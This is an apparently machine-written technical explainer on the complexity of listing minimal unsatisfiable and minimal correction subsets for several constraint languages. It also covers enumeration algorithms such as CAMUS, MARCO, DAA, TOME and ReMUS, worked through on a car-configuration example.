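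If someone ranks the clauses from least to most trusted, a variant of the algorithm starts with the MUS that avoids the least trusted clauses as far as possible. This variant still has polynomial delay, but it may need exponential memory. Someone looking for an error would probably prefer the opposite order, with the most suspect clauses first. But even finding the first explanation in that order is coNP-hard for a slightly richer Horn language, according to Peñaloza and Sertkaya's *Complexity of Axiom Pinpointing in the DL-Lite Family of Description Logics* (2010).

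The MCSes of Horn clauses are harder to list than the MUSes. Defrain and colleagues prove, by translating 3-SAT formulas into Horn clauses, that no output-polynomial algorithm can list the MCSes unless P = NP. They introduce a variable for each occurrence of a literal in the 3-SAT formula. The Horn clauses consist of each variable as a fact, a clause that forbids all the variables from being true together, and one rule per variable. Each rule derives its variable from all the variables of the preceding 3-SAT clause together with the variables for all occurrences of the opposite literal.

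Each known MCS removes either the prohibition, or a fact and the rule that derives it, or two facts for opposite literals. Any other MCS removes only facts, and no two of them are for opposite literals. If it removes the fact for a variable v, v must be false, so the rule for v must have a false condition. That condition can only come from the preceding clause. The same argument applies to that clause, and so on around the circle of clauses. The removed facts therefore include a fact for at least one literal from every clause, and none for opposite literals, which gives a satisfying assignment.

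Listing MSSes is easier for parity constraints, such as "an odd number of x1, x2 and x3 are true". Defrain and colleagues cite an algorithm that lists the MSSes, and therefore the MCSes, of such constraints in incremental-polynomial time.

### Medical ontologies and hard Horn clauses

Large medical ontologies define their terms in a description logic, a language for stating how classes of things are related. Many use the EL family, which can express "and" and "related to some", as in "a disease located in some part of the heart". EL+ also has rules for combining relations. Axiom pinpointing means finding the minimal sets of axioms that imply a given subclass relation.

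Arif and Marques-Silva (2015), in *Towards Efficient Axiom Pinpointing of EL+ Ontologies*, give a small example about endocarditis with seven axioms. Six of them together imply that endocarditis is a heart disease:

- Endocarditis is an inflammation located in the endocardium.
- An inflammation is a disease.
- The endocardium is contained in a heart valve.
- A heart valve is contained in the heart.
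- Whatever is located in a part is located in the whole.
- A heart disease is a disease located in the heart.

The seventh axiom states that a part of a part is a part of the whole. It is true but unnecessary here, because one can apply the fifth axiom twice.

To turn pinpointing into a search for MUSes, a program first runs the standard polynomial-time procedure that derives all subclass relations. It introduces a variable for each axiom and each derived statement, and records every derivation step as a hard Horn clause of the form "if these statements hold, so does that one". Another hard clause states that the relation to be explained is false. Each soft constraint sets the variable of one original axiom to true. A set of axioms implies the relation exactly when its soft constraints contradict the hard clauses, so the MUSes are the explanations.

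The algorithm for Horn MUSes does not work with hard clauses, because it forces a clause by deleting the others with the same conclusion, and hard clauses cannot be deleted. Baader and colleagues prove that with hard Horn clauses no output-polynomial algorithm exists unless P = NP. Hard clauses can encode any combination of soft facts built from "and" and "or", and the MUSes are then the minimal sets of facts that make the combination true.

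The proof uses a hypergraph with three vertices per edge and one soft fact per vertex. A set of chosen facts is inconsistent if it includes every vertex of some edge or at least one vertex of every edge. The edges supply the known MUSes. Another MUS exists exactly when some choice of vertices gives every edge both a chosen vertex and an unchosen one. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a well-known NP-complete problem.

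Baader and colleagues left open whether listing becomes easier when every axiom is soft. Peñaloza and Sertkaya showed that in EL it does not. Using "related to some", they built ontologies in which the final conclusion follows only if certain axioms are all present. Every explanation therefore contains these axioms, so they have the same effect as hard axioms.

Listing can also be harder when one axiom has several conclusions. "A tow bar requires the large battery and stiff springs" means the same as two separate rules, one for the battery and one for the springs, but the choice between these forms can affect how hard listing is. If every axiom has one condition and one conclusion, an explanation is a path from the starting class to the final one, and algorithms can list such paths with polynomial delay. Peñaloza and Sertkaya show that listing is at least as hard as dualization if axioms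 can have several conclusions. They use one axiom per vertex of a hypergraph, which derives all the edges containing that vertex, and ask for explanations of why all the edges follow. These explanations correspond to the hypergraph's minimal hitting sets, so there is no output-polynomial algorithm for listing them if SH is true.

Practical tools nevertheless do well on medical ontologies. Arif and Marques-Silva tested 450 subclass relations from ontologies including GALEN and SNOMED CT, allowing an hour for each. Their program EL2MCS finished on 448, and the earlier EL2SAT finished on 241. The two programs found the same number of MUSes on 429 of the 450. EL2SAT must therefore have found every MUS in at least 186 cases where it ran out of time before proving the list complete.

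A later program, EL2MUS, finished on all but 19 of 500 relations after a step that simplified the inputs. It found 9,948 MUSes for those 19 before time ran out (Arif, Mencía and Marques-Silva, 2015, *Efficient MUS Enumeration of Horn Formulae with Applications to Axiom Pinpointing*). These are good results for a problem with no output-polynomial algorithm, probably in large part because most explanations in these ontologies are small. Baader and colleagues computed one explanation for each of more than 27,000 subclass relations in a version of GALEN. Even before they removed unnecessary axioms, the average explanation had five axioms and the largest had 31.

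Finding even one explanation in a large ontology can still be slow with a simple method. Baader and colleagues needed over seven hours to explain a single relation in GALEN when they started from all of its more than 4,000 axioms and deleted them one at a time. They saved most of this time by recording one derivation of each relation and shrinking only the set of axioms used in that derivation.

EL2MUS instead adds soft clauses one at a time until it reaches a contradiction. The last clause added belongs to every MUS among the clauses added so far, so the program keeps it, discards the clauses it has not reached, and starts another pass. Each pass takes about as long as one complete consistency check, because the program continues its earlier deductions when it adds a clause. A MUS with six members takes about six passes, whereas deletion takes one check for every axiom in the ontology.

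### Two-literal clauses

An implication graph represents a set of clauses with one or two literals each, and its points are the literals. The clause "a or b" gives two arrows, from "not a" to b and from "not b" to a, because if either literal is false the other must be true. A single-literal clause x gives one arrow, from "not x" to x. The clauses are inconsistent exactly when some literal has a path to its negation and a path back.

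A natural way to list MUSes is therefore to list paths. If the customer's wishes include x and y, a path from x to "not y" shows that the two wishes conflict. But a path may contain both a literal and its negation, and then its clauses need not form a MUS. Suppose a customer wants a tow bar and a sunroof, and the rules are:

- A tow bar requires the large battery.
- A sunroof requires the large battery.
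- The large battery requires stiff springs.
- Stiff springs rule out the large battery.

The last two rules make the large battery impossible, so neither wish can be met, even without the other. The graph also has a path from "tow bar" through "battery", "springs" and "no battery" to "no sunroof", which makes the tow bar and the sunroof seem to conflict with each other. This path uses both wishes and all four rules, while each of the two MUSes contains only one wish and three rules.

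An algorithm must therefore look for paths that never contain both a literal and its negation. According to Kullmann and Clewer, a shortest such path between two given literals can be found in linear time. Listing all such paths is harder, and they conjecture that it is possible with polynomial delay. Peñaloza and Sertkaya had already claimed polynomial delay for a description logic with axioms of this kind, but their algorithm does not exclude contradictory paths. To explain why a tow bar rules out a sunroof, it would return all four rules, although the three that make a tow bar impossible are enough.

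Kullmann and Clewer give an algorithm that lists the MUSes containing at least one single-literal clause. It starts from such a clause and follows arrows until the path first reaches the negation of a literal already on it. For the tow bar, the path runs from "battery" through "springs" to "no battery". The same clauses give a second path from "battery" through "no springs" to "no battery", because every two-literal clause provides an arrow in each direction of reasoning. Every MUS with exactly one single-literal clause has two such paths, and the algorithm prints the MUS only for the path that comes first in a fixed order.

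Because of this duplication, the algorithm runs in incremental-polynomial time but not with polynomial delay. After printing m MUSes, it may meet the second path of each before it reaches a new one. The bound on the wait for the next MUS is therefore proportional to the product of m + 1, the number of variables and the length of the input. It is an open question whether another algorithm can avoid these waits.

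Conflicts without single-literal clauses are less well understood. Kullmann and Clewer measure how complicated a MUS is by its deficiency, the number of clauses minus the number of variables, which is always at least one. For example, the MUS {C1, C3, C4} has three clauses and two variables, so its deficiency is one. The four possible two-literal clauses on a and b form a MUS of deficiency two.

For two-literal clauses, shrinking finds a MUS in quadratic time, but deciding whether there is a MUS of deficiency one is NP-complete. A MUS of deficiency one without single-literal clauses needs two chains of implications that share no intermediate variable, for example one from x to "not x" and another back. Finding one path in a directed graph is easy, but finding two that share no intermediate vertex is NP-complete. This result does not show how fast all the MUSes can be listed, because listing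 a special class can be harder or easier than listing everything. Kullmann and Clewer describe the general question as wide open.

### Linear inequalities

Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution. But *Generating All Vertices of a Polyhedron Is Hard* (Khachiyan, Boros, Borys, Elbassioni and Gurvich, 2008) proved that no algorithm can list all the minimal infeasible subsystems, which are the MUSes, in output-polynomial time unless P = NP.

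Their result holds even for inequalities that limit the difference between two unknowns, as in scheduling. Suppose a car's painting must start at most two hours after its washing starts, but also at least three hours after. If W and P are the start times of washing and painting, then P ≤ W + 2 and W ≤ P − 3. Together these give P ≤ P − 1, which is impossible.

We can draw an inequality "v ≤ u + w" as an arrow of length w from u to v. Adding the inequalities around any cycle of arrows cancels the unknowns and leaves "0 ≤ the total length". The system is infeasible exactly when some cycle has negative total length, and the MUSes are the negative cycles that visit no point twice.

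Algorithms can list all the cycles of a graph with polynomial delay, but they can't do the same for only the negative cycles, which may be a tiny fraction of the total. Even deciding whether a given arrow is in a negative cycle is hard. If a graph has n points, one arrow of length n − 2, and all its other arrows have length −1, then a negative cycle through the long arrow must contain n − 1 of the others. It therefore has to visit every point, and deciding whether such a cycle exists is a classic NP-complete problem.

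Listing can be fast even when the membership question is hard, as with Horn clauses. To show that listing negative cycles is hard, Khachiyan and colleagues therefore proved a stronger result: given a graph and a list of some of its negative cycles, deciding whether it has any others is NP-complete.

The title of their paper comes from a geometric version of the same problem. A system of linear inequalities is infeasible exactly when one can multiply its inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them to get "0 ≤ −1". The possible choices of multipliers form a polyhedron, and the inequalities with non-zero multipliers at each vertex form a MUS. An output-polynomial algorithm for listing the vertices of any polyhedron would therefore list MUSes too. Khachiyan and colleagues left open the complexity of listing the maximal feasible subsystems, and so of listing the MCSes.

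By Helly's theorem, a minimal infeasible system with d unknowns has at most d + 1 inequalities. If d is fixed, the number of MUSes is therefore polynomial in the number of inequalities, and a program can find them all by testing every set of up to d + 1 inequalities. If the number of unknowns is not fixed, the number of MUSes can be exponential. For example, if each arrow from p to q in the two-route chain becomes the inequality p ≤ q, and we add the inequality pm ≤ p0 − 1, the resulting 4m + 1 inequalities have 2^m MUSes.

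### Databases with functional dependencies

A functional dependency requires rows that agree in certain columns to agree in another, like the rule that each name has a single address. If the rows are the soft constraints and the dependencies are hard, every MUS is a pair of rows, because each violation involves exactly two rows. A table with n rows therefore has at most n(n−1)/2 MUSes, and comparing every pair finds them all.

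In a graph where each row is a point and lines join conflicting rows, the repairs (MSSes) are the maximal independent sets. A maximal independent set contains no two joined points, and adding any other point would create a joined pair within the set.

Suppose a staff directory allows only one telephone number per person and one person per number. It contains three rows: Brown with number 1, Brown with number 2, and Green with number 2. The second row conflicts with both of the others, so one repair keeps only the second row and the other keeps the first and third.

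There can be exponentially many repairs, but since every conflict is a pair, a program can list them with polynomial delay. A simple method starts from any repair S. For each row v outside S, it adds v to S, removes the rows that conflict with v, and extends the result to a repair. It does the same with every new repair, and stores the ones it has found so that none is listed twice.

This method reaches every repair T. Let S be the repair found that shares the most rows with T. If S were not T, then T would have a row v that S lacks. Adding v to S would remove no row of T, because the rows of T do not conflict with each other. The new repair would therefore share at least one more row with T than S does, which contradicts the choice of S.

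The table compares the five cases. All of them allow exponentially many MCSes, because each can contain many separate conflicts of two constraints.

| Soft constraints | Consistency check | Maximum number of MUSes | Listing all MUSes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horn clauses | linear time | exponential | polynomial delay |
| EL axioms, or facts with hard Horn clauses | polynomial time | exponential | not output-polynomial unless P = NP |
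| Two-literal clauses | linear time | exponential | open; incremental-polynomial for MUSes with a single-literal clause |
| Linear inequalities | polynomial time | exponential | not output-polynomial unless P = NP |
| Database rows with functional dependencies | polynomial time | n(n−1)/2 | polynomial time |

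## How are all minimal unsatisfiable subsets computed from the correction subsets?

CAMUS ("Compute All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets"), which Liffiton and Sakallah published in full in 2008, lists the MUSes of a knowledge base in two phases. It first finds every MCS, then computes the minimal hitting sets of the MCSes, which are the MUSes by the duality theorem. The method does not require constraints of a special form, such as Horn clauses, so it also applies where no fast listing algorithm exists.

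It makes sense to compute the MCSes first because an MCS is usually easier to find than a MUS, and the solver can find all the MCSes without finding any MUS beforehand.

### Phase one: corrections in order of size

CAMUS gives each clause Ci an extra variable yi, called a selector, and replaces the clause with "not yi or Ci". If yi is true, Ci has to hold. If yi is false, the new clause holds anyway, so Ci is switched off. An ordinary solver can then decide which clauses to keep as part of its usual search for an assignment. The steps are:

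1. Set k to 1.
2. Ask the solver for an assignment that switches off at most k clauses. The clauses it switches off form an MCS.
3. Add a blocking clause, which requires at least one member of this MCS to stay on from now on. This excludes the MCS and every larger set that contains it. Return to step 2 until the solver finds nothing more.
4. Drop the limit k and ask whether any assignment satisfies all the blocking clauses. If none does, the list is complete. Otherwise, increase k by one and return to step 2.

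Searching in order of increasing size guarantees that every correction found is minimal. When k reaches 3, for example, the blocking clauses already exclude every set that contains a one-member or two-member correction.

For the car order, k = 1 gives {C1}, and the blocking clause is simply "y1". No other single clause is a correction, and k = 2 gives no new MCSes. With k = 3, the solver finds the other four MCSes, and each adds a blocking clause such as "y2 or y3 or y5". Any further solution would have to keep C1 and at least one member of each of these four MCSes. Such a set hits every MCS and is therefore inconsistent, so the check in step 4 fails and phase one ends.

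Modern solvers save time by recording learned clauses, which are consequences derived from failed attempts. These remain valid when CAMUS adds a blocking clause, but not when it raises k, because a higher limit allows new solutions. The solver therefore starts over only once per value of k. An earlier algorithm by Birnbaum and Lozinskii went through the assignments instead, and found the same MSS again for every assignment that satisfied it. On small test formulas, phase one of CAMUS was several orders of magnitude faster.

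### Phase two: a clause for every correction

Phase two builds a MUS one clause at a time. To keep the hitting set minimal, CAMUS chooses each clause together with an MCS that it alone will hit:

1. Choose a clause c and a remaining MCS that contains it, and add c to the MUS.
2. Delete the other members of that MCS from all the remaining MCSes, so that none of them can join the MUS later.
3. Discard every MCS that contains c.
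4. Discard any MCS that now contains another one.
5. Repeat until no MCS is left.

Step 4 keeps CAMUS from leaving a set that can't be hit. If {C4} and {C4, C6} both remained, CAMUS might choose C6 to represent the larger set. It would then delete C4, and nothing could hit {C4}.

In the car order, {C1} has only one member, so C1 is in every MUS. Suppose CAMUS next chooses C3 to represent {C2, C3, C5}. It deletes C2 and C5 everywhere and discards both MCSes that contain C3. The other two, {C2, C4, C5} and {C2, C4, C6}, shrink to {C4} and {C4, C6}. Step 4 keeps only {C4}, so the result is the MUS {C1, C3, C4}. If CAMUS chooses C5 instead of C3, the result is {C1, C5, C6}. If it chooses C2, which is in all four remaining MCSes, the result is {C1, C2}, with no further choices needed.

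A single run with arbitrary choices finds one MUS in time polynomial in the length of the MCS list, without backtracking. To find all the MUSes, CAMUS tries every choice of clause and MCS at each step. It misses none, because each clause of a MUS belongs to some MCS that contains no other clause of that MUS, so CAMUS can choose the clause to represent that MCS.

But different choices can lead to the same MUS. Once C1 is included, there are 12 ways to choose a clause and one of the four MCSes, and each of the three MUSes results from four of them. CAMUS therefore stores the states it has visited and abandons any branch that reaches one again. This made it up to ten times faster on car-configuration problems.

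Phase two is dualization, so it cannot run in output-polynomial time on every input if SH is true. Liffiton and Sakallah compared this phase with three general dualization programs on the MCSes of the car-configuration problems, and it was at least as fast as all three in all but two cases.

### The car-configuration experiments

Each of the 84 test instances combined a product's configuration rules with a property to be checked. After Liffiton and Sakallah removed duplicate clauses, the instances had about 4,000 to 8,000 clauses each. The time limit was 600 seconds per phase.

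CAMUS found all the MCSes for 49 instances. On the other 35, it had found an average of 26,000 MCSes when time ran out, so the number of MCSes was probably the main obstacle. *On Finding All Minimally Unsatisfiable Subformulas* (Liffiton and Sakallah, 2005) reports that an earlier version of the program also completed phase one on 49 of the 84 instances and listed all the MUSes for 31 of them.

The table shows six of the instances from the 2008 experiments.

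| MCSes | Members of the largest MCS | Time for phase one | MUSes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | 1 | 0.4 s | 1 |
| 212 | 2 | 0.3 s | 15 |
| 242 | 2 | 0.3 s | 32,768 |
| 257 | 2 | 0.5 s | 2^127 |
| 198 | 26 | 0.5 s | 103,442 |
| 59,307 | 51 | 448 s | more than 6 million |

The first five have similar numbers of MCSes, but their MUS counts range from one to 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Phase two produced close to 26,000 MUSes per second on average. At that rate, listing 2^127 MUSes would take about 2 × 10^26 years.

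A short list of MCSes can encode so many MUSes because every MUS must contain at least one member of each MCS, and the numbers of independent choices multiply, as they do for the corrections of disjoint conflicts. For example, suppose 130 MCSes have one member each, 127 have two, and none overlap. Each MUS then contains all 130 single members and one member of each pair, so these 257 MCSes give exactly 2^127 MUSes.

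This is the simplest arrangement that fits the published figures, though Liffiton (2009), in *Analyzing Infeasible Constraint Systems*, says only that the count follows from symmetries among the MCSes. If it is correct, the two clauses in each pair are interchangeable, so one MUS and the 127 pairs are enough to determine all the other MUSes. In the instance with 15 MUSes, some pairs must overlap, because disjoint pairs would make the number of MUSes a power of two.

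A single MUS can also be hard to read. In the first instance, every MCS contains one clause, so the only MUS consists of all 213 of those clauses.

Every instance in the published results had at least one MCS with a single member, perhaps because each instance adds a property to rules that are consistent by themselves. Phase one therefore finds its first MCS immediately and spends little time on sizes that have none. If a knowledge base instead consists of n disjoint conflicts, every MCS has n members, and CAMUS has to rule out all the smaller sizes first.

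The running times are now mostly of historical interest. Liffiton notes on the *CAMUS* web page that the released code uses a very old solver and that a modern one would probably do much better. That could let phase one finish on more of the 84 instances.

### Truncating the corrections

CAMUS cannot print its first MUS until it has found the last MCS. On the 35 unfinished instances, ten minutes of computation produced thousands of MCSes but no MUS. Starting phase two early doesn't help, because a set that hits only some of the MCSes may be consistent. If CAMUS had found only {C1} and {C2, C3, C5}, it might return {C1, C3}, which is consistent. Other methods, described in the next section, search for both kinds of set together and can print MUSes from early on.

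Liffiton and Sakallah propose a different remedy: truncating each MCS as soon as phase one finds it. CAMUS keeps some of the MCS's clauses and permanently deletes the others from the knowledge base. The knowledge base remains inconsistent, because removing only part of an MCS never restores consistency. Phase one then continues on the smaller knowledge base, which has fewer corrections. CAMUS must not later delete a clause it has kept, because the truncated sets found earlier depend on it.

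Suppose CAMUS keeps at most two clauses per MCS in the car order. It finds {C1} and then {C2, C3, C5}, so it keeps C2 and C3 and deletes C5. The remaining five clauses have the MCSes {C1}, {C2, C3} and {C2, C4}, which phase two turns into {C1, C2} and {C1, C3, C4}. Both are MUSes of the original six clauses. The only MUS missing is {C1, C5, C6}, which contains C5. In general, truncation loses exactly the MUSes that contain a deleted clause.

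Keeping one clause per MCS leaves a single MUS. On the 35 instances where phase one had failed, this took between 0.08 and 31 seconds, with a median of about one second. Programs designed to find just one MUS are faster, but these times show that finding one explanation was only a small part of the original difficulty.

With a limit of two clauses, phase one finished on all 35 instances in under two minutes, and on 22 of them in under ten seconds. The limit is approximate because CAMUS sometimes has to exceed it by keeping clauses that it kept before. With a limit of three, phase one finished on 34 instances. The median number of truncated sets rose from 185 to 369, but the number of MUSes often rose much more. It went from 248 to 434,035 on one instance, from 1,198 to 4,869,852 on another, and only from 2 to 3 on a third.

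The number of MUSes a truncated run returns therefore depends heavily on the limit and is a poor estimate of how many the knowledge base has. It is also hard to choose a limit that will give, say, a hundred MUSes. Liffiton and Sakallah suggest estimating the number during phase one and truncating more severely as the estimate grows, but their estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

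Another variant looks for dissimilar MUSes. It keeps one clause per MCS, so each run gives one MUS, and it counts how often each clause has appeared in the results so far. From each new MCS, it keeps the clause with the lowest count. On the car order, three runs go as follows:

1. All counts are zero. From {C2, C3, C5} it keeps C2, which gives {C1, C2}.
2. C2 now has a count of one, so it keeps C3 from the same MCS. This leads to {C1, C3, C4}.
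3. C2 and C3 both have a count of one, so it keeps C5, which leads to {C1, C5, C6}.

Three runs thus find all three MUSes. However, the rule is only a heuristic for favouring clauses that have not appeared yet. It does not guarantee that the next MUS will be new or that the MUSes found will cover every cause of the inconsistency.

### Blow-up caused by the encoding

The original car-configuration files contained many duplicate clauses. As with the merged rule books, each duplicate multiplies the MUSes without adding disagreement. In the instance with a single MUS of 213 clauses, duplicating ten of those clauses would have produced 1,024 MUSes. Removing exact duplicates is easy, but it does not catch a rule restated in different clauses.

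Translating high-level statements into clauses is a bigger source of repetition. A statement such as "these two 32-bit numbers are equal" becomes many clauses, and a solver has no record of which clauses belong together. Constraint grouping restores this information by giving all the clauses from one statement the same selector variable. CAMUS then switches whole statements on and off, and returns MUSes and MCSes made of statements.

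Liffiton and Sakallah tested grouping on 31 instances that Reveal, a hardware verification system, had produced from three microprocessor designs. Without grouping, phase one finished within 600 seconds on only five instances. With grouping, it finished on all 31 in under two seconds each, and every instance had between two and nine MCSes. The table gives some examples.

| Clauses | Statements | MCSes found without grouping | MCSes with grouping |
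|---|---|---|---|
| 5,976 | 10 | more than 62,056 | 2 |
| 98,290 | 23 | more than 15,196 | 2 |
| 161,242 | 16 | 327 | 2 |
| 92,213 | 54 | none before the time limit | 9 |
| 138,197 | 15 | 39 | 2 |

According to the set sizes in Liffiton's *CAMUS Results*, the instance in the last row has one MUS, which consists of 39 clauses but only two statements. Removing any one of those clauses breaks the conflict, as does removing either statement, but someone working with the original design could recognise only the two statement-level corrections. In these instances, nearly all of the blow-up came from the encoding.

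Reveal needs several MUSes at a time. It first checks a simplified model of a design, which may produce an apparent error that the real design rules out. Each MUS gives a reason why that error is impossible, and Reveal adds the reason to the model to exclude a whole class of similar false alarms. Liffiton reports that 9 of 20 test cases ran out of time after one to two thousand rounds when Reveal used one MUS per round, but all nine finished in 7 to 93 rounds when it used several.

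Grouping loses detail, since a MUS made of statements doesn't show which part of a statement is responsible. More is lost when the groups are arbitrary. In a project on locating faults in circuits, Liffiton and other researchers put clauses into groups of 20 to make phase one practical. The MCSes were only approximate, because a group could include clauses that had nothing to do with the fault, so the researchers used them to narrow down the circuit for a slower, exact program. The combination solved 24 of 26 instances, compared with 16 for the exact program alone.

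Some repetition remains even without duplicates or a wasteful translation. In Liffiton's example, seven meetings need rooms at the same time, but there are only five rooms. One clause per meeting requires it to have a room, and one clause for each room and pair of meetings prevents those meetings from sharing that room. These 112 clauses have 27,587 MUSes, but swapping meetings with each other and rooms with each other generates all of them from just 14.

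A program could in principle store the 14 MUSes and the permitted exchanges instead of the complete list. Liffiton looked for a similar reduction in the MCSes of the car-configuration instances, using symmetries of their clauses. For most instances, at least half of the MCSes were needed to represent the rest, so such exchanges explain little of the large number of MCSes.

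## How do algorithms return explanations before the search is finished?

Unlike CAMUS, MARCO ("Mapping Regions of Constraints") looks for MUSes and MCSes in a single search, and it can return its first MUS as quickly as a program that finds only one. Liffiton and Malik published it in 2013, and Previti and Marques-Silva independently published a nearly identical algorithm the same year. *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015) merged the two and compared the result with earlier programs.

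### A map of the explored subsets

MARCO keeps a formula called the map, which records the subsets whose consistency it already knows. The map contains only selector variables, one per constraint, and yi is true if Ci is in the subset. An assignment that satisfies the map therefore describes an unexplored subset. At first the map is empty and every subset is unexplored. MARCO then repeats these steps:

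1. Ask a solver for an assignment that satisfies the map. The corresponding subset is called the seed. If there is no such assignment, stop.
2. Check whether the seed is consistent.
3. Shrink an inconsistent seed to a MUS, or grow a consistent one to an MSS, and print the result.
4. Add a clause to the map. After a MUS, the clause requires at least one of its members to be absent, which excludes the MUS and all its supersets. After an MSS, the clause requires at least one member of the corresponding MCS to be present, which excludes the MSS and all its subsets.

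Every round gives a new result. If a seed shrank to a MUS that MARCO had already found, the seed would be a superset of that MUS, and the map would have excluded it. The same reasoning applies to growing a seed.

The table shows a run on the six clauses of the car order. The solver returns a seed as large as the map allows, and the shrink procedure tests the clauses in numerical order.

| Seed | Consistent | Result | The map now requires |
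|---|---|---|---|
| C1 to C6 | no | MUS {C1, C5, C6} | not all of C1, C5, C6 |
| C1 to C5 | no | MUS {C1, C3, C4} | not all of C1, C3, C4 |
| C1, C2, C3, C5 | no | MUS {C1, C2} | not both C1 and C2 |
| C2 to C6 | yes | MCS {C1} | C1 |
| C1, C4, C6 | yes | MCS {C2, C3, C5} | C2 or C3 or C5 |
| C1, C4, C5 | yes | MCS {C2, C3, C6} | C2 or C3 or C6 |
| C1, C3, C6 | yes | MCS {C2, C4, C5} | C2 or C4 or C5 |
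| C1, C3, C5 | yes | MCS {C2, C4, C6} | C2 or C4 or C6 |

After these eight results, the solver finds that no subset satisfies the map, so both lists are complete. Any such subset would have to contain C1, so it could not contain C2. If it contained C3, it could not contain C4, and the last two requirements would force it to contain both C5 and C6, which is forbidden. If it did not contain C3, the fifth and sixth requirements would force it to contain the same forbidden pair.

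The run takes 23 consistency checks, eight for the seeds and 15 for shrinking, although there are 64 subsets. Step 4 keeps the number of checks low. The fourth result alone settles all 32 subsets that lack C1.

### Why the MUSes tend to come first

The map allows any unexplored subset as a seed, and the choice of seed determines which answers appear early. Large sets are more likely to be inconsistent than small ones, so MARCO uses a maximal seed, to which no constraint can be added without leaving the unexplored region. It finds one by setting the solver to try "true" first for every selector.

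The first seed is then the whole knowledge base, and shrinking it is the ordinary task of finding one MUS. MARCO can use any program for this step, so no other enumerator can find the first MUS faster.

Maximal seeds also make the grow procedure unnecessary. If a maximal seed is consistent, MARCO has already explored every larger set. None of those sets can be consistent, because the map would then have excluded the seed as well. So the seed is already an MSS.

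Maximal seeds tend to produce MUSes first, but this isn't guaranteed. In the third round above, the solver could equally have returned C2 to C6, which is a maximal seed but consistent. Minimal seeds tend to produce MCSes first, because most of the early seeds are consistent. Any inconsistent minimal seed is already a MUS and needs no shrinking.

Liffiton and colleagues tested the programs on 300 instances from the MUS track of a 2011 solver competition, with a limit of 3,600 seconds. The instances ranged from 70 clauses to 16 million. MARCO with maximal seeds found at least two MUSes on 235 instances and more than 100 on 137. The next best program, CAMUS with each MCS truncated to two clauses, found at least two on 58 instances and more than 100 on 28. No program listed every MUS for more than 30 instances.

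CAMUS still found more MUSes on about 20 instances. Once CAMUS has all the MCSes (or truncated ones), it no longer needs to check consistency, whereas MARCO has to shrink a new seed for every MUS. On some of these instances, CAMUS output millions of MUSes before MARCO finished shrinking its first seed.

### The cost of knowing that the list is complete

A knowledge base of m contradictory pairs has m MUSes, one for each pair, and 2^m MCSes. Until MARCO finds a given pair, every maximal seed contains both of its members and is inconsistent. MARCO therefore finds all m MUSes in the first m rounds.

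MARCO cannot stop there, because the map still allows every MSS. Each MSS needs a separate round, because the clause MARCO adds for it excludes only its subsets, and no MSS is a subset of another. With 20 pairs, MARCO prints 20 MUSes and then 1,048,576 MSSes. If each round takes a millisecond, MARCO runs for about 17 minutes after the last MUS with 20 pairs, and about 35 years with 40.

However it chooses its seeds, a program that can only test whether sets of constraints are consistent needs at least one check for each MUS and each MCS to confirm that it has listed them all. Suppose it never checks some MSS called M. All its other checks would give the same results if M were inconsistent. But M would then be another MUS, because all its smaller subsets are consistent. The program therefore can't rule out a missing MUS until it has checked M. By the same reasoning, it has to check every MUS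 to rule out a missing MCS.

Programs that examine the contents of the constraints can do better. The pairs share no variables, so a program can treat each pair as a separate knowledge base with one MUS and two MCSes. The clauses are also Horn. Peñaloza and Sertkaya's algorithm lists the MUSes of Horn clauses and proves the list complete without listing any MCSes. No such shortcut is known for most kinds of constraint.

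### Starting from smaller seeds

Bailey and Stuckey's DAA ("Dualize and Advance"), from 2005, could already output MUSes before it had found every MCS. It starts by growing the empty set into an MSS and recording the complement, which is an MCS. It then computes all minimal hitting sets of the MCSes found so far and checks each for consistency. If a hitting set is inconsistent, it is a MUS and needs no shrinking, because any MUS inside it must also hit every known MCS. When DAA finds a consistent hitting set, it grows that set into the next MSS.

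For the car order, DAA first grows the empty set to {C1, C3, C5}, so the first MCS is {C2, C4, C6}. The minimal hitting sets of this MCS are {C2}, {C4} and {C6}, all of which are consistent. Growing {C2} gives the MCS {C1}, and the minimal hitting sets become {C1, C2}, {C1, C4} and {C1, C6}. The set {C1, C2} is a MUS.

DAA's weakness is that it computes all the hitting sets in every round. Three disjoint MCSes of 100 members each have a million hitting sets. Stern and colleagues later avoided this problem by computing one hitting set at a time, and MARCO's map also avoids it. However, DAA can use Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithm, which guarantees that it finds hitting sets in quasi-polynomial time, whereas each of MARCO's searches for a seed could take exponential time. In practice, these searches take a negligible share of MARCO's running time, and shrinking and growing take most of it.

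Later programs therefore try to make shrinking faster. *Tunable Online MUS/MSS Enumeration* (2016) presents one of them, TOME, which picks a small unexplored set and a large one that contains it, then connects them by a chain of sets that adds one constraint at a time. If the small set is consistent and the large one is not, the chain changes from consistent to inconsistent at exactly one point. Binary search finds this point in about log₂ *n* consistency checks for a chain of *n* sets, so ten checks are enough for 1,000 sets.

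For the car order, the sets in the chain from the empty set to all six clauses become unsatisfiable when C2 joins C1. TOME can then shrink {C1, C2} and grow {C1}. It can also postpone a shrink that looks likely to take a long time. The user controls this by setting how far along the chain the first unsatisfiable set may lie.

In the original test, with 294 instances from the same competition and a limit of 60 seconds, MARCO found at least one MUS on 51 instances and the best versions of TOME did so on 60. MARCO found at least one MSS on 51 instances, and the best versions of TOME did so on up to 152. However, both programs used a simple shrink procedure in this test, even though good ones exist for clauses.

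ReMUS goes further and keeps reducing the set in which it searches. Bendík, Černá and Beneš (2017), in *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets*, describe the steps:

1. Find a maximal seed within the current set and check it.
2. If the seed is inconsistent, shrink it to a MUS. Then choose a set that contains this MUS and has 90 per cent as many constraints as the seed, and search that set in the same way.
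3. If the seed is consistent and only one constraint of the current set is missing from it, record that this constraint belongs to every MUS in the current set. If several are missing, add each of them to the seed in turn and search the resulting inconsistent sets.

After ten reductions, the seeds are at most about a third of their original size. The constraints added in step 3 also speed up shrinking. Each one belongs to every MUS of the set it completes, so the shrink procedure doesn't have to test it.

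The recursion has a similar completeness problem. A small set may contain no further MUS, but ReMUS can establish this only by exploring all of that set's subsets. A later version stops exploring a set after finding more than ten consistent seeds in a row and returns to the larger one.

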